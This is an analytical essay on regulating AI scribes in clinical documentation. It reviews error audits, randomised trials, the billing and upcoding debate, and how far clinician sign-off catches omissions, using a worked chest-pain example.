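| NHS guidance and supplier registry | Evidence the supplier certifies itself | Hospitals report through NHS systems | Hospitals audit notes, by their own methods | NHS England can tell hospitals to stop using a product |
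| US certification after HTI-5 | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary checks by the hospital | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |
| California's AB 3030 | None | None | None | None |
| Texas consumer law | Support for advertised claims only | None | Periodic checks on Pieces' compliance | None |
| US privacy law | None on accuracy | Data breaches only | None on accuracy | None |

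The case for relying on other rules is reasonable in England, at least for evidence before sale, because the alternative under device law was a Class I declaration that nobody outside the company had to check. The case is much weaker in the United States, where the only rules on the quality of a scribe's notes are voluntary or depend on what the maker advertises.

In both countries most of the work falls on hospitals and practices, which are badly placed to do surveillance alone. If a scribe makes a serious error in one note in 500, a GP practice that audits 50 notes a year has about a one in ten chance of seeing even one such error. If 200 practices pooled their audits, they would have 10,000 notes and could expect to find about 20. A device maker has to collect this kind of information across its customers, but separate local audits may never be combined. DCB0129 requires the scribe's maker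 to respond to incidents it hears about, but someone must first notice and report them.

Recall is the device-law power that other rules replace least well. The closest substitute came in June 2025, when NHS England told NHS bodies to stop dealing with suppliers that did not meet its standards. Correcting a faulty scribe fixes only future notes, even if, as defenders could argue, the company can do it for every user in an afternoon because the software runs on its servers. Oskrochi and colleagues describe an error in QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk used by GPs, after which clinicians had to review patients wrongly scored over seven years. A scribe that had dropped allergies from notes would require a similar review, and hospitals that had deleted the recordings would have little to check the notes against.

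## How the draft note affects diagnosis, treatment and payment

A scribe that leaves symptoms out of notes endangers patients only if somebody acts on those notes. The MHRA accepts that a note can have clinical value, but its guidance gives no estimate of how often drafts are wrong or how far the errors spread. Researchers have measured errors in drafts and changes in billing, but they have rarely traced an error in a draft to its effect on a patient.

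### Routes from the note to a decision

At the next appointment the patient may see a different clinician, who reads the last note instead of asking for the whole story again. If the note omits a symptom, nothing prompts the clinician to ask whether the patient still has it.

Referral letters have a similar effect. A specialist, or a nurse following the specialist's rules, uses the letter to decide how urgently to see the patient, usually without speaking to them.

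The problem list and the medication list can affect care even when nobody opens the full note. Prescribing software checks a new drug against the medicines and allergies on file, and a doctor covering for a colleague may read little else. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 recorded medication interviews and compared its output with a pharmacist's record of them. The scribe omitted less when it had video as well as sound, presumably because people hold up a packet without reading the label aloud.

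GP practices use the codes in patient records to find people who are due for a check, software uses the codes to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and health services count them to measure the quality of care. A patient whose record lacks the right code is left out of all three.

Clinicians also paste old text into new notes, so an error from one visit can reappear for years. Scribes may reduce this copying because they write from the day's conversation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, found less copied-forward text with a scribe. But tools that also read the existing record could carry old errors into new notes again. The NHS pharmacist Khozam, in *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology*, warns that an unlabelled AI note becomes input for later drafts, so every later system and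 clinician builds on its mistakes.

### A consultation about chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old woman sees a GP about indigestion. While describing her meals, she mentions that she gets chest pain on the stairs at work and that it goes away when she rests. Pain that comes with effort and stops with rest can be angina, a sign of narrowed arteries in the heart. The GP asks how often it happens and means to come back to it, but spends the remaining minutes on diet and an acid-reducing drug, then refers her to a stomach specialist. The scribe's draft covers the indigestion well but omits the chest pain, and the GP signs it at the end of a full clinic.

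Four outputs now share the omission, and each matches a function that the MHRA treats as administrative.

| Output | What it contains | Likely effect | MHRA example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the consultation | Indigestion after meals | The next doctor asks about meals, not stairs | 2 |
| Entry for the problem list | Indigestion | A doctor who glances at the list sees no sign of a heart symptom | 3 |
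| Suggested code | Indigestion | A search for patients with chest pain misses her | 4 |
| Referral letter | Indigestion, with treatment started | The specialist's team books a routine appointment | 5 |

Listing angina as a possible diagnosis would have made the software a medical device, but leaving out the symptom does not.

The coding step could have caught the omission if the tool took its codes from the transcript. It would find the words "chest pain" there and could suggest a code for that symptom, and the GP might then notice that the note leaves it out. A tool that took its codes from the summary would miss the symptom. The MHRA's example covers both kinds of tool, and the choice between them has no effect on the product's legal status, though it could matter to this patient.

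The GP may still remember the remark that evening and ring the patient, or she may tell the specialist about the stairs herself. A tired GP typing the note unaided might also have left out the stairs. How much a scribe changes the risk that an omission affects care depends on how often drafts omit something important, how often the clinician puts it back, and how complete the clinician's own note would have been.

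### How often drafts are wrong

The same patient's draft note could contain errors other than omissions. A hallucination is content that nobody said and no source supports, such as a normal heart examination that the GP never carried out. If the software assigns words to the wrong speaker or person, her father's heart attack may be recorded as her own. Kuhn also describes drafts that reverse a meaning, for instance by recording breathlessness that the patient denied, and drafts that overstate certainty, such as by turning "probably indigestion" into a firm diagnosis. When a patient corrects a date or a dose during the visit, the draft may keep the earlier version.

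The most detailed audits use staged consultations, in which researchers know what the note should contain. Kuhn summarises two, both from 2025. Anderson and colleagues ran 14 staged clinic visits through five scribes, which on average omitted or misrecorded 26.3% of key clinical elements. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors, which suggests that drafts left out about one key element in five. Biro and colleagues examined 44 drafts from two commercial products and found at least one error in 70% of them, with an average of 2.9 errors per draft.

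*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six products on standardised primary care visits. All six left something out, but none made mistakes with names or numbers. Better transcripts did not always lead to better notes. Two products with "good" transcripts wrote "excellent" notes, and one with an "excellent" transcript wrote a "good" note. Anderson and colleagues found that 19.5% of transcript errors reached the note. The language model may have corrected the rest from context, or dropped the sentences that contained them.

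*Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) reports lower hallucination rates, of around 1% to 3%, and notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. Rates also depend on whether they are measured per sentence or per note. If 2% of sentences contained a hallucination, a note of 30 sentences would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one, so a low rate per sentence could be consistent with the finding that most drafts have an error.

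None of these percentages separates serious errors from trivial ones. An average of 2.9 errors could mean three clumsy phrases or a missing heart symptom, and neither Kuhn nor Topaz and colleagues give the share that clinicians judged serious. The studies are small, and vendors have probably changed the underlying models since 2025, so current products may do better, but buyers would struggle to find out. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reports that few independent studies have evaluated these tools' accuracy. Some products keep no recording or transcript that a hospital could use to check the note.

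### Compared with notes that people write

Clinicians' own notes are a low standard for comparison in some respects because they can leave out a lot. Topaz and colleagues cite a home nursing study in which nurses never documented about half of the problems they had discussed with patients. Some of those problems were minor or outside the nurses' remit, so not every omission was a mistake. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also describes omitted data as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation.

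In direct comparisons, AI scribes usually write fuller notes than clinicians do, with slightly more errors. Kuhn reports that Palm and colleagues compared scribes' notes with specialists' notes for 97 visits, without telling the reviewers which were which. The scribes' notes were more thorough and better organised, but wordier and more likely to contain hallucinations. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 pairs of outpatient notes, and the scribe averaged 37.06 out of 40 against the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe scored higher on thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) and a little lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

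These results are the best evidence for the administrative view, because a fuller note is more likely to mention the stairs. However, a reviewer who scores a note without knowing everything the patient said can spot disorder or a contradiction, but not a missing symptom. The staged audits avoid that problem, but most have no human-written notes for comparison. A study is still needed in which clinicians and AI scribes document the same real consultations and both sets of notes are checked against the recordings.

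Comparing AI scribes only with doctors' unaided notes leaves out human scribes, who cost more but already work well. In randomised trials cited by Topaz and colleagues, physicians were more than four times as likely to rate a note accurate when a human scribe had helped to write it.

### Accents, languages and complicated visits

Topaz and colleagues cite research on home nursing visits in which speech recognition software transcribed Black patients less accurately than white patients. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* says error rates differ between speakers because developers train the software largely on widely used languages. These errors pass into a draft note that reads as smoothly as any other, so the doctor gets no hint that the transcript was poor.

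Researchers have measured these differences in speech recognition, not in finished notes. Most transcript errors never reached the note in Anderson and colleagues' audit, so a large gap in transcription might shrink in the final note, but it might also cause extra omissions for the patients whose speech the software transcribes least accurately. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) describes the evidence on multilingual and interpreted consultations as notably sparse. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says clinicians have already reported problems with visits that are not in English.

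Ekstrom also reports that accuracy falls as consultations become more complex. Average accuracy therefore makes scribes look safer than they are, because routine visits such as blood pressure checks raise the average, while patients with several conditions have the most to lose from an omission. Kuhn advises more caution when a visit involves an interpreter, several family members, cognitive impairment or reasoning that the doctor does not say aloud.

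Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in real use and found that none broke results down by language or demographic group, and none made a structured comparison of AI notes with human ones. Ekstrom proposes a staged audit that would measure errors in transcribing words, then errors in identifying speakers, then omissions of clinical content, with each rate broken down by language, accent and dialect. This audit could show where errors that disadvantage some patients enter the note and whether later steps correct them.

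### From a wrong note to a harmed patient

The clearest evidence that documentation errors can injure patients comes from older dictation software. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which the software transcribed "normal vascular flow" as "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In another, an error about a tumour's position led to surgery on the wrong site. People acted on these notes, and the Royal College of Physicians argues that they will also act on notes produced by AI scribes.

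The audits of AI scribes establish that drafts contain errors and that some errors pass from the transcript into the note. It follows from how the products work that errors also reach letters and codes, because the later tools take the earlier text as input. It is reasonable to infer that some patients are harmed as a result, and the review *For the record* concludes that omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's management can occur. But scribes also record things that a hurried doctor would have left out, and a note that preserves the chest pain could prevent a late diagnosis, so the net effect on patients could be good or bad.

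A trial could measure that effect directly, but it would have to be very large. Suppose documentation errors delay a serious diagnosis in 1 in 5,000 consultations when doctors write their own notes, and scribes double the rate. A trial would need roughly 118,000 consultations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned whole clinics rather than single consultations. A trial of that size is possible, since one American health system used scribes in more than 2.5 million consultations in 14 months, according to Topaz and colleagues.

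A cheaper study would split the question in two:

1. Record several thousand consultations, assign each at random to a scribe or to the doctor's usual method, and have reviewers compare the signed notes with the recordings. This would give the rate of serious omissions under each method, after the clinician's corrections.
2. Take the referral letters that left something out, restore the missing fact in a second version, and send one version or the other at random to the staff who triage referrals. This would show how often the omission changes the urgency of the appointment.

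Multiplying the two results would give an estimate of how many patients wait longer because of a scribe and how many wait less. The second step would cost little, and researchers could start it with the omissions that audits have already found.

### Higher bills after adoption

Payment is the only area where researchers have studied what happens after the note leaves the doctor, because every claim is recorded. American insurers generally pay for an office visit according to its level, from 1 to 5, and pay more for more complex visits. Hospitals receive more for an admission when the record lists complications. Coding intensity is the share of visits or admissions billed at the higher levels. A fuller note can support a higher level even if the doctor did nothing different.

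Studies of individual physicians find modest gains. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco analysed nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. Adopters' billable work rose by 1.81 relative value units a week, or 5.8%. Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* puts this at $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. Adopters also completed 0.8 more visits a week, and the researchers could not tell how much of the gain in billable work came from extra services and how much from more complete coding. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a study across several health systems that found a gain of $167 a month per adopter, from seeing more patients.

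Vendors advertise much larger sums. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a health system that gained $1,004 per clinician per month after its visits shifted towards levels 4 and 5. That is six times the Mass General Brigham estimate, and it comes from material published by the scribe's maker. Vendors have every reason to publish their best customers' results, but their claims also indicate what hospitals are buying. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) observes that companies that once sold scribes as relief from typing now promote them as a source of revenue.

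### Fuller documentation or upcoding

Upcoding means billing for more complexity than the patient's condition or care justifies. Insurers suspect that AI is increasing it. Hospitals reply that the tools record work doctors always did but failed to write down, though both can happen at the same hospital.

The insurers' strongest evidence concerns anaemia after childbirth. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. In the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with it rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a transfusion, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. An insurer audited cases at one outlying hospital system and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria.

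That audit's findings are hard to explain as better record-keeping, but the wider figures are easier to explain that way. The fast-growing hospitals started at 4.0% when the others were at 7.9%, so part of the rise may have been catching up, and doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron instead of a transfusion. The researchers also chose these hospitals for their growth, which guaranteed a steep rise.

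The link to AI is weaker still, because it rests mainly on timing. Digital Health Insights notes that the insurers' research is not definitive about AI's part in the higher costs. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports that a single hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced its use of AI, compared with 0.9% elsewhere in the state. It also estimates that AI coding tools may account for $663 million in inpatient spending. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports a newer estimate from the insurers of $942 million through 2025.

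The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims unsubstantiated and points instead to older, sicker patients, simpler cases moving out of hospital and changes in the coding rules. It adds that insurers have themselves upcoded on a large scale in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older people. That accusation is relevant to the insurers' credibility, but it does not explain the anaemia audit. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies selling billing tools blame the payment system.

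Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports that at six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. Like hospitals, Trilliant Health thinks more complete documentation is a likelier cause than fraud. But the study has no comparison group, its period starts years before most doctors had a scribe, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. It cannot show how much of the rise the scribes caused or whether the extra codes were right.

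A diagnosis that someone adds to support a claim can also affect the patient's later care, because it can remain on the problem list, where the next doctor treats it as fact. The woman with chest pain might then have a record that lists conditions she barely has and omits the one symptom that needed attention. Hospitals have a financial reason to look for missing diagnoses that raise the bill, but they may have no such reason to look for a missing remark about the stairs.

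Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. PHTI warns that such cuts also fall on practices without AI scribes, which are more often small, rural or independent and never had the extra revenue that scribes brought.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are leading a nationwide study of scribes and health spending. If it relies on claims, it can show whether billing rises faster where doctors adopt scribes, but not whether the patients were as ill as their codes imply. To check that, an auditor would need to compare a sample of claims with the consultations behind them. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of signed notes against the audio, and Trilliant Health argues that scribes have made the evidence for such checks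 easier to collect. Both proposals depend on hospitals and vendors keeping the recordings.

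## What pilots and trials have measured

When techUK welcomed the British exemption, it said the evidence on scribes had matured. Much of that evidence comes from pilots and trials in which hospitals measured whether scribes save time and relieve exhausted staff. In most of them, clinicians liked the tools, and few reported any harm to a patient. Supporters of the exemption can reasonably find this reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on whether these studies would have detected harm if it had occurred.

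### The randomised trials

NEJM AI published two randomised trials of AI scribes in late 2025. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered about 72,000 consultations, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. UCLA and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded it.

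The other trial took place in University of Wisconsin clinics. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report that researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians, to receive a scribe made by Abridge starting in week 1, week 7 or week 13 of a 24-week study. This let them compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting for it. The university's hospital system and the NIH funded the trial. Abridge contributed no money, and the hospital bought the licences.

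The table gives the main results. The Wisconsin figures come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects that fit the data.

| | UCLA, DAX | UCLA, Nabla | Wisconsin, Abridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the scribe | 33.5% of 24,696 visits | 29.5% of 23,653 visits | 38% of 71,487 notes |
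| Time spent on notes | 1.7% less (from 9.4% less to 5.9% more) | 9.5% less (17.2% to 1.8% less) | 0.36 hours a day less (0.55 to 0.17 less) |
| Burnout | 2.83 points better on a scale of 10 to 50 (1.28 to 4.37) | 2.69 points better (1.14 to 4.23) | 0.44 points better on a 5-point scale (0.25 to 0.62) |

The time savings at UCLA were small. Physicians with access to Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the scribe saved about 23 seconds per note. That average includes the 70% of visits in which physicians did not use Nabla. If the whole effect came from the other 30%, the scribe saved over a minute on each of those notes.

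The measured time savings are much smaller than vendors have promised. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) quotes Microsoft's claim that DAX saves an average of five minutes per consultation. The UCLA trial could not show that DAX saved any time. The same paper cites a study of 99 DAX users who saved about 46 seconds per patient but spent more time on records after hours.

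The burnout results are more consistent, since burnout improved with all three products. However, both trials measured it by questionnaire, among clinicians who wanted a scribe and knew whether they had one. UCLA recruited through emails and referrals from department leaders, according to the trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, and Wisconsin accepted only clinicians willing to use the technology. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect enthusiasm, which could fade.

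Wisconsin's other main outcome, professional fulfilment, rose by 0.14 points, too little to count as a meaningful improvement. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but when the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the saving shrank to 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and was no longer statistically significant. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* announced that the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day. That is closer to the reduction in work outside hours than to the more robust reduction in time on notes, which was about 22 minutes.

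*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes another randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn. The trial also found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

### Larger studies without randomisation

Hospitals have also run much larger studies that did not assign scribes at random. One, which Mass General Brigham helped lead, compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 colleagues at the same institutions who did not. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled patient time (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7). They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

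Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger improvements. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the scribes caused. The part they didn't cause could be substantial, since UCLA's control group improved almost half as much as the Nabla group without any scribe.

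Large totals can make small savings look impressive. Ekstrom cites a report that more than 7,000 physicians at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in ten weeks. That averages about 14 minutes a week per physician, although heavy users presumably saved more.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which pooled results from many studies, rates the certainty of the evidence on scribes as limited, partly because most of it concerns Abridge and DAX. That makes the evidence less useful for Britain, where 86% of the 141 GPs using scribes whom Blease and colleagues surveyed used Heidi, which neither NEJM AI trial tested. DAX and Nabla had different effects on time in the same hospital system, so results for one product are a poor guide to another.

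Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports a study in which clinicians using AI scribes spent modestly less time documenting but produced longer notes. Longer notes take the next clinician longer to read, which may offset some of the time saved.

### How the trials recorded safety

The UCLA researchers recorded one mild adverse event. On average, physicians said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, with scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common problems.

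The Wisconsin trial had two main outcomes and ten secondary ones, none of which was harm to patients. The researchers did assess note quality, using a language model to score 7,966 randomly chosen notes. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5 and thoroughness 4.57. These averages are high, but a few notes could still contain dangerous mistakes.

The trial compared the AI scribe with clinicians' usual methods, which were mostly typing and templates. Only 12 of the 66 clinicians had used human scribes. After the trial, UW Health expanded the AI scribe to hundreds of clinicians and cut the number with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. The trial did not test whether the AI writes notes as safely as the human scribes it replaced. The AI may not save more time than human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study at two emergency departments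 in which human scribes cut documentation time by 36%.

One American pilot made safety its main subject. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and checked 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations, bias and material that did not belong. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if uncorrected. This method is better than asking for general impressions, and other hospitals could copy it cheaply. But a physician who has forgotten a patient's remark will not notice that it is missing, and 356 notes are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. If one note in 5,000 contained a fatal mistake, a sample that size would have about a 7% chance of including one.

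### What a trial of this size could detect

The UCLA physicians used a scribe in about 15,250 visits. Suppose again that scribes double the rate of delayed serious diagnoses from 1 in 5,000 consultations to 2 in 5,000. Those visits would then have produced about six delayed diagnoses instead of three. Six would not have been convincing evidence of harm, because six or more would occur about 9% of the time even if scribes had no effect.

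A fair test would compare the groups as randomised, but physicians assigned a scribe used it in only a third of their visits, which makes any harm harder to detect. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in delayed diagnoses, scribes would have had to raise the rate roughly eightfold. That calculation also assumes that every delayed diagnosis came to light during the two-month trial, when many would have emerged only later.

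The UCLA trial recorded no serious events, which still puts a limit on the risk. When a study observes no events in a given number of cases, the true rate is probably below three divided by that number, or about 1 in 5,000 for the UCLA visits. If researchers learned of only one in ten serious errors, the limit rises to about 1 in 500. The American health system that used scribes in 2.5 million consultations could then have had between zero and 5,000 serious errors. The 27,000 scribe notes in the Wisconsin trial cannot narrow this range, because that trial did not count harm.

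The trial is evidence against frequent and obvious harm, and supporters of the exemption are right to cite it. If scribes had injured one patient in 500 in a way that doctors noticed, the researchers should have received about 30 reports, but they received one, of a mild event.

Afshar, who led the Wisconsin trial, compared scribes to a new drug whose maker has to prove that it works. The comparison also applies to rare harms. Drug trials are usually too small to find them, so regulators require companies to report side effects once the drug is on sale. Scribe trials have similar limits, but companies that sell scribes outside device law don't have that duty to report.

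### The British evaluations

The largest British study is Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NHS England sponsored it, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*. The study covered nine NHS sites, including outpatient clinics, a GP practice, mental health services, an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service. All nine used a scribe made by Tortus, a British company whose chief executive and staff are among the collaborators thanked in the report.

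At five of the sites, observers timed clinicians working first with their usual methods and then with the scribe. With the scribe, clinicians spent a median of 86.5% of the session talking to, listening to or examining the patient, up from 70.0%. Appointments were 8% shorter, and clinicians reported less mental effort. The results cover time, workload, surveys and interviews, but not harm to patients.

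The study had no control group, so its results could also reflect changes that would have happened anyway or the effect of being watched. The definition of direct care also favours a scribe, because observers counted typing in front of the patient as indirect care. A doctor who stopped typing would score higher even if the conversation stayed the same. Still, a rise of 16 percentage points is large, and patients probably benefit when a doctor looks at them instead of a screen.

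The national projections are much weaker. In one emergency department, the scribe cut documentation by about six minutes per task, and the report estimates that this let each staff member see one more patient per shift. It then applies the result to 11,055 emergency doctors in England, assumes they could use 80% of the saved time for patients, and arrives at 9,259 extra attendances a day. That is 0.84 extra patients per doctor per day, so if each doctor gains one patient per shift, about 84% of them would have to be working on any given day.

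Two features of the study matter for regulation. The hospital had asked Tortus to obtain medical device accreditation, so the main British evidence in favour of scribes comes from a product whose maker had accepted a device maker's duties. Tortus also switched off updates for the whole study so that every site used the same version, which hospitals cannot usually count on. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor controls the tool, and that nobody can guarantee a scribe will work in week 15 as it did in week 2. The study's results therefore apply less well to a scribe that changes every month.

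The main figures from Oxford University Hospitals' pilots are self-reported by users. Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026) reports that 87% of users said the scribe reduced their administrative time and 99.7% of patients agreed to its use. High consent shows that patients accept the technology, but they rarely see the notes and cannot judge their accuracy.

In the Midlands pilot, the vendor supplied a limited number of temporary licences. Cresswell and colleagues interviewed clinicians before they started and about a month later, but did not measure errors or harm. All the clinicians described themselves as confident with technology, so less confident colleagues might have struggled more. Some findings still concern safety indirectly. The notes were sometimes generic, which encouraged defensive record-keeping and made it harder for clinicians to recall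 the patient and the context.

Blease and colleagues asked GPs about errors. Of the 141 who used scribes, 80% said they spent less time on documentation and 55% rated the notes better than standard ones. But 32% encountered errors often or always, and 44% found them in 10% to 30% of their documentation. At that rate, a GP who used a scribe for all 28 patients seen in a day would find errors in roughly three to eight notes. Most GPs considered the errors minor or moderate, but 20 of the 141 described them as significant to critical.

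These answers cannot give a rate of harm, because the GPs could report only the errors they had noticed, and the survey did not ask them to check notes against recordings or follow up patients. Blease and colleagues acknowledge that early adopters may also be kinder in judging a tool they chose. The answers are still useful because they come from ordinary practice, without a research team watching. They suggest that the low count of safety events at UCLA reflects errors that doctors corrected, errors that nobody reported, or both.

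More British evidence is coming. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) introduced the first phase of a rapid evaluation in the NHS in February. Another phase will follow, and HSSIB's investigation will look at harm directly.

### Whether saved time makes care safer

Critics object that these studies did not measure harm, but supporters can reasonably answer that scribes may also prevent it. Tired doctors make mistakes, and a doctor who types through a consultation may miss what the patient says. If scribes reduce exhaustion and let doctors attend to the patient, they may prevent more errors than they cause. A regulator that counted only errors in the notes would then miss the larger effect.

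The evidence that scribes improve attention is fairly good. In Singapore, observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations, with and without a scribe that the hospital had built (Tan, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). With the scribe, eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1% of the consultation and documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes, but consultations were no shorter. The Wisconsin researchers interviewed 20 patients, who described clinicians as more attentive and said that discussions went beyond the problem they had come with. A GP who was listening more closely might have returned to the chest pain on the stairs that the woman mentioned before she left.

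The evidence linking attention or lower burnout to fewer medical errors is weaker. Ekstrom notes that burnout correlates with more medical errors, but doctors reported those errors themselves. The connection could also run the other way, since making a serious mistake is exhausting. Neither NEJM AI trial measured whether doctors with scribes made better diagnoses. It is also unclear why burnout fell. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the Mass General Brigham study, thinks the time savings were too modest to explain it fully. UCLA Health has completed a follow-up study, registered as *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), which may help with the question of attention, but patients' experience does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

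The reply also depends on which patients get the saved time. Great Ormond Street's projections allocate most of it to additional patients, and clinicians in the Mass General Brigham study saw slightly more patients. In Singapore, the time went to patients the clinicians were already seeing. A hospital can justify buying a scribe by the extra appointments or by the extra attention each patient gets, but it cannot count the same minutes towards both.

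Some of the time saved may come from doctors reading drafts less carefully, rather than from software doing the typing. The main outcome of the UCLA trial could not distinguish between the two, so signing drafts unread would also have counted as time saved. John Mafi, the trial's senior author, said that the technology requires "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance".

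## Whether clinician sign-off catches the errors

The case for leaving ordinary scribes outside device law depends partly on how many serious errors clinicians catch when they review a draft. There is much better evidence on how much clinicians edit drafts than on which errors they miss.

### What a clinician needs to check a draft

*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing a draft. In a survey by Blease and colleagues, nearly half of the GPs who used scribes saw 26 to 30 patients a day. At 4.5 minutes each, 28 drafts would take just over two hours. In the UCLA trial, the physicians assigned to Nabla had also spent 4.5 minutes on a whole note before they got the scribe. The settings differ, but editing at the simulation's pace could use up all the time a scribe saves.

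Most clinicians check a draft against their memory of the consultation, which fades. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians at the University of California, Davis rated drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after. The physicians may have signed the notes sooner. Still, a GP who leaves the morning's drafts until evening has to separate one patient's remarks from those of two dozen others.

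Clinicians could settle most doubts about a draft note by checking a transcript or recording, but some products keep neither. Clinicians also cannot catch some errors from memory. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) describes simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in relaying the patient's words, one scribe reproduced eight and the other all ten. The clinician heard only the interpreter's version, so the draft would match what they remembered. A doctor typing the note would have recorded the same mistakes, so the scribe adds little risk here, but sign-off does not protect against them either.

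Clinicians who know where drafts tend to go wrong can read those parts first. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes, after a panel of AI models had tried to refute each finding. The most important errors clustered in a few places, above all in allergies and medicines. Two of the three products wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the draft recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Fox and colleagues sell tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although they released their method free.

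Finally, the clinician needs a reason to check carefully. The Davis physicians rated 94.7% of drafts free of serious errors, so a clinician who only skimmed them would usually miss nothing serious. That experience encourages automation bias. Delegates at an MHRA workshop, cited by Fox and colleagues, warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Better drafts could therefore lower the share of errors that clinicians catch. This is uncertain, because most research on automation bias, like the FDA's concern about it, focuses on software that makes recommendations. Ekstrom calls the bias's effect on AI-written notes an open empirical question.

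### Why a missing symptom is harder to notice

A GP reviewing a draft can recognise a false entry, such as a normal heart examination that never happened, but omissions are harder to catch. If the draft leaves out a patient's chest pain on climbing stairs, the GP has to recall the consultation unaided and compare what mattered in it with the note. When the note reads like a complete account of indigestion, nothing in it prompts the GP to make that check.

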